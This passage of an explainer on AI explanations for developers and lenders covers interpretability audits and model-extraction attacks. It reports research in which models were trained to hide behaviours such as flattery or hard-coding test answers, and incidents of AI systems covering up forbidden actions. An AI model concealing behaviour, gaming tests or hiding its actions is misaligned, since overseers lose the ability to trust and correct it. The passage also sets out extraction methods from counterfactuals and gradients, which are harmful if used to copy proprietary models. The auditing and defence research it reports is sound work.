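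Suppose the lender's model simply averages the outcomes of ten similar past borrowers to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying. Six of them repaid, so the estimate is 60%. One of the four recorded defaults is a clerical error. The formula predicts that removing it will raise the estimate to 66%, which is close to the 66.7% that retraining on the other nine borrowers gives. The approximation is much worse for large deletions. If the developer removes all four defaults, the formula predicts 84%, but retraining gives 100%.

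The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is often untrue of large neural networks. H also has a row and a column for every weight, so developers have to approximate it when a network has millions of weights.

Orgad and colleagues cite several successful uses. Koh and Liang (2017) used influence functions to detect mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. Agia and colleagues (2025) identified training demonstrations that made a robot perform worse, and reached state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. But a high score shows only that an example affected the model. An accurate record of an unusual default can have as much influence as a clerical error, so someone has to check the record before deleting it.

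Sometimes the fault lies in a whole batch of data. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that answered an English prompt in Russian. Its developers traced this to training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language. That explanation is ideal for a developer because it identifies the examples to repair and also accounts for other odd replies. It came from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. But Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, could guess the cause in this case and three others from the same work, given only a description of the behaviour.

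### Finding a misleading cue

A model may also fail because it relies on a cue that usually goes with the right answer but does not determine it. To find the cue, a developer can edit the input and see whether the failure goes away.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this in a system called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, and an investigating model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

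In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplied a random fraction by the first, rounded down and added the second, so with inputs of 10 and 2 it returned numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error. A user could avoid it by renaming the parameters. Gemma's developers could train the model on programs with misleading names, so that it has to follow the arithmetic.

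The method is weaker when an edit changes several things at once or when behaviour shifts for no apparent reason. In one example, the heroine of a generated story changed from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. Karvonen and colleagues filter out such cases before using the results to test other tools. They trust the measured effects of the edits but expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete.

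Methods that don't run such experiments can report cues that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that feature attribution and several other techniques can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted social emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. A developer can check for a similar problem by running an explanation tool on an untrained copy of the model. If the explanation looks just as convincing there, it is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned.

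### Editing and steering a model

Some methods change a model's internal computation without full retraining. Model editing changes the weights that seem responsible for a behaviour. Steering keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. To make a steering vector for honesty, for example, a developer records the activations for pairs of honest and dishonest responses and subtracts the dishonest activations from the honest ones. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model answers should make it more honest.

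Side effects are the main risk, even in the lending model. Suppose the developers decide that the model penalises debt too heavily, and change that weight from −0.8 to −0.6. The applicant's score rises from −3.1 to −0.7, but the lender still refuses her. The same change raises the score of someone with an income of 40, debt of 18 and savings of 10 from −1.4 to 2.2. That person now gets a loan, although nobody had checked whether the refusal was a mistake. In a neural network, the same weights can contribute to many behaviours. Orgad and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether an intervention changes its target without affecting unrelated behaviour, and whether it also works on other inputs and models.

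Developers also want to know whether steering a model through its internal representations works better than simpler methods. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared ways of making a language model's output express a chosen concept. Prompting (asking the model in words) did best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, were not competitive. Methods that read internal representations were better at detecting whether a concept was present than at steering. These results count against steering as a first choice for developers who can prompt or fine-tune the model, but steering might still help where both fail.

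### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers test whether explanations help people find faults by planting a known fault and seeing who finds it. An early example, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), planted faults in the training data, the model and the test inputs of image classifiers. Attribution methods could reveal reliance on a misleading background but did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. Human participants given attributions failed to identify the defective models and judged mainly by the models' predictions.

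Later tests gave the work to AI agents. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to disclose it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could chat with each version and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

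| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers with the opening words supplied, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with the model's text. Without the second model to write prompts, they did no better than chat alone. Tools that used the model's internals helped mostly on the easiest versions, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On those versions, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest versions, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

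Sheshadri and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the agent used its tools. Honesty steering often made models produce false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A stronger agent might well have used this clue, so the success rates depend on the agent as well as the tools. People can also succeed at such tasks; in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a language model.

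Success also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted race and gender biases in clinical models and asked an agent to recover them. When the agent had only a model's text to work from, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model put its bias into words. A high score may therefore reflect how often the model states its bias more than the agent's skill at auditing.

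An experiment on medical prediction models is closer to lending because it uses a similar kind of data. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on stroke patients' records and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies predicted too little risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value of a variable such as blood pressure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only submit inputs and read the predictions, and it did not know which models had planted flaws.

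GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and listed it first in 68 of those. The three misses were all of the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals. A short program that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the program, because Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the experiment does not show how well the model would find a kind of flaw it had not been told about.

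False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small in the model. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems per run in the clean models (17.3 on average) than in the flawed ones (10.0), so a developer who saw only its list could not tell which models needed repair. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check each report against the model before a person reads it, which looks practical because the checks need only more queries.

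The experiment also gives evidence on whether the unexpected relationships a model learns are discoveries or accidents of the data. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 such relationships in the clean models, and only 11% of them held for patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. Its descriptions of the models were very accurate overall, so the problem was largely in what the models had learned. A developer who wants to know whether a pattern is real has to test it on new data.

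### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to test this for three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders and two that describe activations in words. They gave an agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. They knew the right answers because CHIVE had already run each edit. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This result held for two models under study and for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

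All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves unrelated content in a model's activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, and that an agent can find it by looking for anything that doesn't belong. A natural error usually depends on something already in the prompt, like the parameter names in Gemma's case. The tools nearly always detected both the cue and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

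The test did not allow the agent to intervene on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Developers are free to intervene, and when they can edit the input and rerun the model, they should probably do that first. Tools that read activations matter more when no simple edit would settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it had noticed it was being tested. It is also hardest to check whether the tools are right in these cases.

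### How laboratories now set their priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of focus. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research.

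This is partly because the complete account proved difficult, but demand had also grown. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers who read only a model's text may miss problems. AI systems had also been involved in real incidents, including attacks on computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wanted to find out why. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

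This need not conflict with Karvonen and colleagues' result on the same kind of tools. Monitoring only requires detecting that something suspicious is present, which these tools seem to do fairly well, whereas finding the root cause of an incident requires the causal link, which the tools rarely provided. Anthropic's investigators can also run experiments on the model, so they don't have to depend on the tools alone.

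Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. The two teams' choices suggest that people with unusually good access to models no longer expect full explanation soon enough to rely on it, though this does not prove that full explanation is impossible.

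### Applicants and developers compared

A fact that is useless to an applicant can help a developer fix the model. For example, the people whom Ustun and colleagues found without recourse could not erase an old default, but a developer could stop the model from using it.

| | Decision subject | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Can change | Their own circumstances, or an error in their data | Training data, weights, inputs and where the model is used |
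| Relevant cases | Their own | Many, including ones nobody has complained about |
| Needs to know | The inputs used, the reasons, and which feasible changes would work | Which faulty records, misleading cues or internal components cause repeated errors |
| Sign of success | A corrected record, a successful challenge or an approval | Fewer errors on new cases, with no damage elsewhere |
| Common failure | Advice that is impossible or irrelevant | False leads, and repairs with side effects |

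## How explanations reveal the model behind them

A rival cannot see the weights of a lender's model, so it has to infer them from what the lender tells applicants. In model extraction, an outsider submits inputs to a secret model, collects the outputs and uses them to train a copy, called a surrogate model.

Researchers mostly judge these attacks by fidelity and the number of queries they need. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the original. It differs from accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, because a perfect copy repeats the original's mistakes. Queries matter because many services charge for each one and watch for unusual traffic.

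A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be a poor copy of the model. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 90%. Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. The review *SoK* points out that ordinary test data may never reach some branches of a decision tree, so a surrogate could get those branches wrong and still score well. An exact copy gives the same answer as the original for every input, although its internal numbers may differ. For example, doubling all four numbers in the lending formula changes the scores but none of the decisions.

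### What the lending model gives away

From a refusal, the rival learns only that one combination of income, debt and savings is on the wrong side of the decision boundary. To find the boundary from refusals and approvals alone, the rival could keep income at 30 and savings at 5 and try debts between 0 and 12, halving the remaining range each time. The rival would need 11 answers to find the threshold of 8.125 to within 0.01, but only one counterfactual explanation if it states the threshold.

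The input gradient equals the model's weights. A rival who has the gradient and the score of −3.1 can subtract the weighted inputs, which sum to 6.9, from the score to get the constant, −10. Recovering the weights from SHAP values takes slightly more work. Applicants with incomes of 30 and 50 have income SHAP values of −5 and 5. Dividing the difference of 10 by the income difference of 20 gives the weight, 0.5. Two full SHAP explanations therefore reveal all three weights, as long as the two applicants differ in every input.

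Now suppose the lender gives the applicant the nearest approved point by straight-line distance, with no limits on what she can change. The shortest path to a flat plane is perpendicular to it, and the weights point in exactly that direction. The change is therefore a multiple of the weights:

3.1 / (0.5² + 0.8² + 0.3²) × (0.5, −0.8, 0.3) ≈ (1.58, −2.53, 0.95)

Adding this to her figures gives an income of 31.58, a debt of 9.47 and savings of 5.95. The rival does not know the weights, but can subtract her original figures from the counterfactual and use the three differences as weights. Since the counterfactual is on the boundary, its weighted total is the minimum for approval. The rival then approves anyone for whom 1.58 × income − 2.53 × debt + 0.95 × savings is at least 31.63. This is the lender's formula multiplied by about 3.16, so apart from rounding it makes the same decision for every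 applicant.

A counterfactual that changes only debt reveals much less. It gives one point on the boundary, and many planes pass through that point. If the rival knows that the lender chose the smallest total change, it can also conclude that debt has the largest weight in absolute value. With the debt weight set at −0.8, the weight for income could still be anything from −0.8 to 0.8.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz et al., 2026) proves general versions of both results. For a linear model with any number of inputs, one counterfactual reveals the boundary if the distance measure is differentiable, as straight-line distance is. The points at a fixed straight-line distance from the applicant form a sphere, and a plane can touch a sphere at a given point at only one angle. If distance is instead the sum of the changes to each input, the points form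 a shape with flat faces and corners, and a plane can touch a corner at many angles. For these distances, called polyhedral, the paper's procedure normally needs one more counterfactual than there are inputs, so 4 for the lending model and 21 for a model with 20 inputs.

Logistic regression, which many lenders use, also has a flat decision boundary, so the results apply to it. Otto and colleagues note that banks often face restrictions on nonlinear models, partly because regulators want models that people can interpret. Lenders with the strictest duties to explain their decisions may therefore have the models that are easiest to copy.

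Offering several alternatives can remove the protection that single-feature advice gives. Suppose an applicant learns from one letter that an income of 36.2, a debt of 8.125 or savings of 15.33 would each have been enough. These are three points on the boundary, and three points that are not in a line determine a plane. The weights are inversely proportional to the changes of 6.2, −3.875 and 10.33. Such a list helps applicants, but for a small linear model it reveals the whole boundary.

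| What the lender releases | What a rival learns about the lending model |
|---|---|
| A refusal | One point on the refused side |
| A score | One equation in four unknown numbers |
| An input gradient | All three weights, plus the constant if the score is known |
| SHAP values for two applicants | All three weights |
| The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance | The whole boundary |
| A counterfactual that changes only debt | One point on the boundary |
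| One counterfactual for each of the three inputs | The whole boundary |

### Copying neural networks from gradients

A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, so one gradient no longer gives away the model. Milli and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0)

Each of the h hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. While the same units are active, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. When an input crosses the point where one unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's weights.

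For example, suppose the lending model also subtracts 0.4 × max(debt − 0.5 × income, 0), a penalty for owing more than half of one's income. For someone with an income of 30, the gradient is (0.5, −0.8, 0.3) at a debt of 12 and (0.7, −1.2, 0.3) at a debt of 16. The difference, (0.2, −0.4, 0), gives the weights of the hidden penalty.

Milli and colleagues' algorithm searches along a random line for these jumps and records the difference at each one. It then uses some of the network's output values to work out which side of each jump the unit is active on. They proved that, with high probability, this produces an exact copy of the network using on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs, d. Using output values alone would take at least on the order of d × h queries, because the network has about that many weights and each query returns one number.

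The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained surrogates to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original, and compared them with surrogates trained on outputs alone. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

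Copying a one-layer model on MNIST took one query with a gradient, compared with 784 without. For a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the surrogate reached 95% accuracy on MNIST after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. The same kind of network on CIFAR-10 took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks on CIFAR-10, gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about 10.

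The attack worked even when the inputs were random noise instead of realistic images. With noise, 10 gradient queries produced a surrogate of the MNIST convolutional network that was 84% accurate, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one that was 71% accurate. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an input to make a clearer picture, gave almost no protection.

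These accuracy figures do not show how often the surrogates agreed with the originals, including on mistakes. Comparing query counts also makes gradients look more efficient than they are per number released, because one gradient for an MNIST image has 784 entries, one for each pixel. Still, gradients give a real advantage to an outsider who pays for each query or can make only a few.

### Copying neural networks from counterfactuals

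Lenders would probably be more willing to send applicants a counterfactual than a gradient. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) were the first to study attacks based on counterfactuals, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. Their method treats each counterfactual as an extra training example with the opposite answer. They tested it on neural networks trained on three datasets: Adult, used to predict whether Americans earn more than $50,000; COMPAS, which contains criminal records from Florida; and Default Credit, which covers Taiwanese credit card users. The table gives the surrogates' fidelity when the attacker had data like the original training data.

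| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89% | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 87–89% | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 97% | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The ranges cover different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Knowing the original network's design made little difference. Fidelity rose further when the service returned several varied counterfactuals for each query, so offering alternatives can reveal more about nonlinear models as well as linear ones.

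The comparison with answers alone probably exaggerates the advantage. On Adult, the answers-only surrogate predicted people's real incomes with 76% accuracy, about the same as predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000, so it may have learned almost nothing from its 8,059 queries. When the attacker knew nothing about the population and submitted random combinations of features, 1,000 queries with counterfactuals gave a fidelity of 84–86% on Adult, only slightly better than this weak surrogate's 81%.

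Treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples causes a systematic error. In the running example, the lender refuses the applicant, who scores −3.1, and approves her counterfactual, which scores about 0. A surrogate trained on only these two answers will tend to put its boundary halfway between the two points, at a score of about −1.55. It would then approve many people whom the lender refuses.

Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, fixed this by submitting the counterfactual as a new query and asking for its counterfactual. These two points are on opposite sides of the boundary and about equally close to it, so a copy that puts its boundary halfway between them is about right. They proved that one such pair is enough to copy a linear model exactly. They also tested the method on neural networks trained on five datasets, including two on consumer credit, and averaged the results over 100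 runs. With few queries, it had higher fidelity than the method of Aïvodji and colleagues on all five datasets. The gap narrowed as the number of queries grew, since any method does well with enough data.

Their attack needs the service to explain approvals as well as refusals, by telling successful applicants what would have got them refused. Lenders have little reason to do this, so Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, studied attacks that use counterfactuals only for refused applicants. They train their surrogate to give each counterfactual an approval probability of about 50%, as the original model does near its boundary, rather than treat it as a clear approval. If two models agree at a point and neither's output changes quickly, they must also nearly agree close to that point. On Adult, COMPAS, and two datasets of credit card and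 home-equity borrowers, this method gave higher fidelity than that of Aïvodji and colleagues.

Dissanayake and Dutta also proved how fast an attack can improve when the service returns the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance. For any smooth boundary, the line from the applicant to that point is perpendicular to the boundary where they meet. Each counterfactual therefore gives a flat plane that touches the boundary, and many such planes together approximate its shape. If the set of approved inputs has no dents or holes, the expected share of disagreements after n random queries is at most of the order of

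n^(−2/(d − 1))

where d is the number of inputs. With 3 inputs, this is 1/n, so doubling the queries halves the bound. With 21 inputs, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many queries. Curved models with many inputs may therefore be much harder to copy closely than the linear results suggest, although the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error and a clever attacker need not choose queries at random.

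### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether debt is above 10, and each combination of results leads to a decision. The boundary between decisions consists of flat pieces, each at a fixed value of one input. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed that this structure lets an attacker recover a tree exactly and know that the copy is exact.

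Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that refuses anyone with a debt above 10 or an income below 25. The attacker starts with all incomes from 0 to 100 and all debts from 0 to 40, and asks for the nearest counterfactual to the midpoint, an income of 50 and a debt of 20. The counterfactual has a debt of 10, so the attacker splits the range there. Above 10, a second query finds no counterfactual, so the lender must refuse everyone in that part. Below 10, the nearest counterfactual to the midpoint reveals the cut-off at an income of 25. Two more queries confirm that the lender's decision is the same throughout each of the remaining parts, which gives the attacker an exact copy of the tree after five queries.

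The steps that find no counterfactual make certainty possible, because a single query showing that none exists within a range establishes the decision for every input in that range. Ordinary answers cover one input at a time, so they could always miss a small region with a different decision.

Khouna and colleagues measure an attack's efficiency using competitive analysis, which they borrow from the study of robots that explore unknown buildings. It compares the number of queries an attacker needs with the number someone who already knew the tree would need to prove that a copy was correct. In the worst case, their method needs about 3.4 times as many queries for a tree with two inputs and five cut-offs on each, and about 305 times as many for a tree with five inputs and five cut-offs on each. They proved that no method that repeatedly divides the range in this way can guarantee a better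 ratio.

In practice, their attack did much better than the worst case. They tested it on trees trained on Adult, COMPAS and three other datasets, and on random forests trained on COMPAS. It reached 100% fidelity with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the only earlier exact attack on trees, which also needed the service to identify the branch that produced each answer. For any number of queries, it had higher fidelity than surrogates trained with DualCF or the method of Aïvodji and colleagues. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because large forests contain many redundant trees.

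### How much explanations add to ordinary answers

An attack that uses explanations may succeed for other reasons, such as a better choice of queries. *SoK*, which covers 25 studies of privacy attacks, recommends measuring the added leakage by subtracting the attacker's result without explanations from the result with them, keeping prior knowledge and the number of queries the same. Many studies change several things at once. In one of the cleaner comparisons *SoK* describes, adding feature attributions raised surrogates' accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on two simple image datasets and by 7 to 9 points on two harder ones.

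The added leakage also depends on what the service already returns. If a lender gives exact scores, a rival can estimate the gradient by raising each input slightly and seeing how the score changes. For the lending model, this takes four scores, which also reveal the constant, so hiding the gradient would protect very little. An image model with 784 inputs would take 785 scores. If the lender returns only approvals and refusals, an explanation saves the rival more queries.

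*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects for an earlier attack called Autolycus, which starts from a few records and alters the features that LIME or SHAP ranks highest. By default, LIME also sorts each numerical feature into four ranges, so an explanation might refer to "debt above 11". Autolycus places new queries just beyond the ends of the ranges given in the explanation. The researchers tested five types of model on six datasets, with up to 1,000 queries for five of the datasets and 100 for the sixth.

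The rankings were almost useless on average. Choosing features by SHAP's ranking instead of at random lowered fidelity by 0.16 percentage points, and using LIME's ranking lowered it by 0.64. The ranges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 41 points for one model that predicts suitable crops.

But LIME takes the ranges from its background data, not from the model. It sets them at the quartiles, so "debt above 11" would mean that a quarter of the people in that data owe more than 11, even if the model has no threshold there. An attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same ranges. In the 12 cases where the service's ranges had clearly helped, the attacker's own ranges worked as well. For the crop data, a single record of each type was often enough. The service's ranges were consistently better, by about 5 points, only when the attacker had no records for most of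 the possible answers.

Magara and colleagues then built Cutpurse, an attack that uses no explanations. It calculates its own ranges, tries more varied inputs, and searches between pairs of inputs that get different answers to find the boundary.

| Attack | Explanations used | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic search | None | 68.8% |
| Basic search with ranking | LIME ranking | 69.6% |
| Autolycus | LIME ranking and ranges | 76.3% |
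| Basic search with the attacker's own ranges | None | 76.8% |
| Cutpurse | None | 80.1% |

Withholding LIME's ranges would weaken Autolycus but not Cutpurse. All five attacks assume that the service returns probabilities and that the attacker knows the type of model. The study did not test gradients or counterfactuals, and it tested attributions only as a way to choose which features to alter, so it is consistent with the SHAP calculation for the lending model, where the exact values reveal the weights. A letter that lists income, debt and savings in order of importance reveals far less about the model to a rival than one that gives their exact SHAP values.

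More detailed explanations do not always leak more about the model. According to *SoK*, LIME and SHAP values for individual pixels gave Autolycus too little information to copy image models. *SoK* also describes an attack for which two refined versions of the gradient worked well on some image datasets and less well on another. Khouna and colleagues found that surrogates trained with the two earlier methods had higher fidelity when the service gave approximate counterfactuals instead of the nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. Their own exact attack requires the nearest counterfactuals. How much an explanation leaks depends on whether it lets the attacker locate the boundary with less effort than they would otherwise need, which has little to do with how informative it looks to an applicant.

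### Leakage of personal data

Membership inference, which reveals whose records were in the training data, harms borrowers rather than the lender. An attacker can use the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual, because models often treat records they were trained on differently from new ones. *SoK* reports that in one test on home-equity borrowers, such an attack identified 5.1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who were not. On several other combinations of data and method, it did little better than guessing. Average results can hide serious risks to a few people, because unusual records tend to leak more. An applicant's own explanation can also be sensitive, because anyone who knows the lending model's weights and averages can calculate her income, debt and savings from her SHAP values of −5.0, −1.6 and −1.5.

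### Where the attacks may fail in practice

In most of these attacks, the outsider can submit any input. That is harder when a lender requires documents, because a rival can't easily produce payslips for 1,000 invented applicants. An online tool that estimates eligibility from unchecked figures is much more exposed. Aïvodji and colleagues add that an attacker could spread queries across many accounts. Their own attack can also send all its queries at once, without adjusting later ones to earlier answers, which makes it hard to distinguish from normal use. For a linear model, limiting the number of queries may not help, because a few genuine refusal letters could be enough to reveal the model.

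The exact results also require exact counterfactuals. If the lender rounded the nearest counterfactual to an income of 32, a debt of 9 and savings of 6, the rival would estimate the ratio of the weights as 1 : −1.5 : 0.5 instead of 1 : −1.6 : 0.6, and the surrogate would misclassify some applicants near the boundary. Khouna and colleagues' attack also requires the service to find the nearest counterfactual within any range the attacker names. Magara and colleagues point out that real services rarely offer this. The attacker also has to know which inputs the model uses, and the lender must not retrain the model during the attack.

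Adapting advice to the applicant can also reduce leakage. If her income is fixed, the nearest counterfactual she can reach changes only her debt and savings, by about −3.4 and 1.3. The rival learns the ratio between those two weights but nothing about the weight of income. However, a second letter, to someone whose savings are fixed, would reveal the ratio between the weights of income and debt.

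## Ways to explain decisions while protecting the model

A lender that has to explain its refusals can control how much its explanations reveal about the model. It can make each explanation apply to fewer people, add noise, round the figures, or limit how many explanations one person can request. It can also mark its explanations so it can later show that a rival copied the model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these defences as fragmented and hard to choose between, and says that protecting a model without making it less useful is particularly difficult where the stakes are high.

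### True explanations that cover few people

A rule-based model is easy to explain, but each rule reveals the decision for everyone it covers. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) introduced Faithful Defense, a method that gives refused applicants explanations that are true of the model but cover as few people as possible.

The method works on decision sets, which are collections of rules that each have one or more conditions. The lender refuses anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule. For example, a decision tree that refuses anyone with a debt above 10 or an income below 25 becomes a decision set with two rules. Scorecards that give points for bands of income or debt can also become decision sets, and Zhong and colleagues say this type of model is the most common in financial risk scoring. The method would also work on the lending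 formula if the lender replaced exact amounts with bands.

Let r be the set of conditions in a rule that the applicant meets, and let e be an explanation, which is a set of conditions that are all true of her. Zhong and colleagues call the explanation faithful if

r ⊆ e

The explanation has to include the whole rule, but it can add other facts about the applicant. In one example, a lender's model refuses anyone with an income under 5K. The lender could give a refused 19-year-old the explanation "income under 5K and age at most 20". This is true because the lender refuses everyone who fits it, but a rival who reads it does not learn that the lender also refuses older people with incomes under 5K.

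Zhong and colleagues defend this definition by pointing out that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people aged up to 20 and one for older people. The split model would make the same decisions, and the narrower explanation would be one of its complete rules.

### Choosing what to add

An explanation that listed everything about the applicant would cover almost nobody else, but it would be too long to read. Faithful Defense therefore limits the number of added conditions to some number l and solves the following problem:

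minimise the number of people in the data who meet every condition in e, with r ⊆ e and at most l added conditions

Each added condition excludes some of the people the rule covers. Leaving as few people as possible therefore means choosing the l conditions that together exclude the most. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. Finding the best solution can take a very long time in the worst case, but a simple greedy method gives a reasonable one. It repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most people not already excluded.

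Suppose that 100 people in the lender's data have incomes under 5K. Of the facts true of the applicant, "age at most 20" would exclude 70 of them, "no savings" 60, and "rents" 50. The greedy method adds the age condition first, which leaves 30 people. Of those 30, suppose 5 have savings and 15 own their homes. The method then adds "rents", even though "no savings" would have excluded more of the original 100. The explanation now covers 15 people instead of 100.

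The greedy method always excludes at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the number of people that the best choice would exclude. This guarantee limits leakage only weakly, because leakage depends on how many people remain. If the best choice would exclude 950 out of 1,000 people and leave 50, the greedy method could exclude only about 600 and leave 400. Zhong and colleagues also offer an exact version, which uses an integer program. It usually takes seconds, while the greedy version usually takes less than a tenth of a second.

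Before creating a new explanation, Faithful Defense checks whether a past one fits the new applicant and, if so, reuses it. Without this reuse, one 19-year-old might receive "income under 5K and age at most 20" and another "income under 5K and no savings". A rival who saw both would notice that only the income condition appeared twice.

### Tests on credit data

Zhong and colleagues trained decision sets on three credit datasets and let simulated attackers submit 2,000 queries to each. The attackers knew how each feature varied on its own but not how the features varied together. They chose queries at random outside the regions that past explanations covered, by an active-learning method that looks for informative cases, or by moving an important feature just past the limit stated in an explanation. The attackers then trained a decision tree, a random forest or boosted trees as the surrogate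 model. They also used the explanations as rules in the surrogate, so that anyone who matched one was refused.

| | FICO | German credit | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,459 | 1,000 | 480 |
| Features | 23 | 20 | 11 |
| Accuracy of the decision set | 71.3% | 75.5% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy of boosted trees | 73.0% | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| False positive rate of LIME explanations | 19.78% | 15.71% | 3.33% |

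On the FICO and German data, attackers who received the narrowed explanations usually made worse copies than those who received the full rules or rules with randomly added conditions, even after 2,000 queries. In some runs, the copies were about as poor as those made without explanations. The advantage was less clear on the loan data, which covers only 480 people. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the method helps more on larger datasets, though the small sample also makes the measurement less precise.

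The false positive rate is the share of people approved by the model who match an explanation given for a refusal. For Faithful Defense, it is zero by design. LIME's explanations had the same form as the rules but only approximated the model, so on the FICO data they matched about a fifth of approved people. The 3.33% rate on the loan data corresponds to at most three people, because the test set had 96.

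True explanations also help attackers more. When attackers altered important features, Faithful Defense sometimes protected the model at least as well as LIME for the first 1,000 queries, but slightly worse after that because attackers could safely build the true explanations into their copies of the model.

### Whether a narrowed explanation is useful

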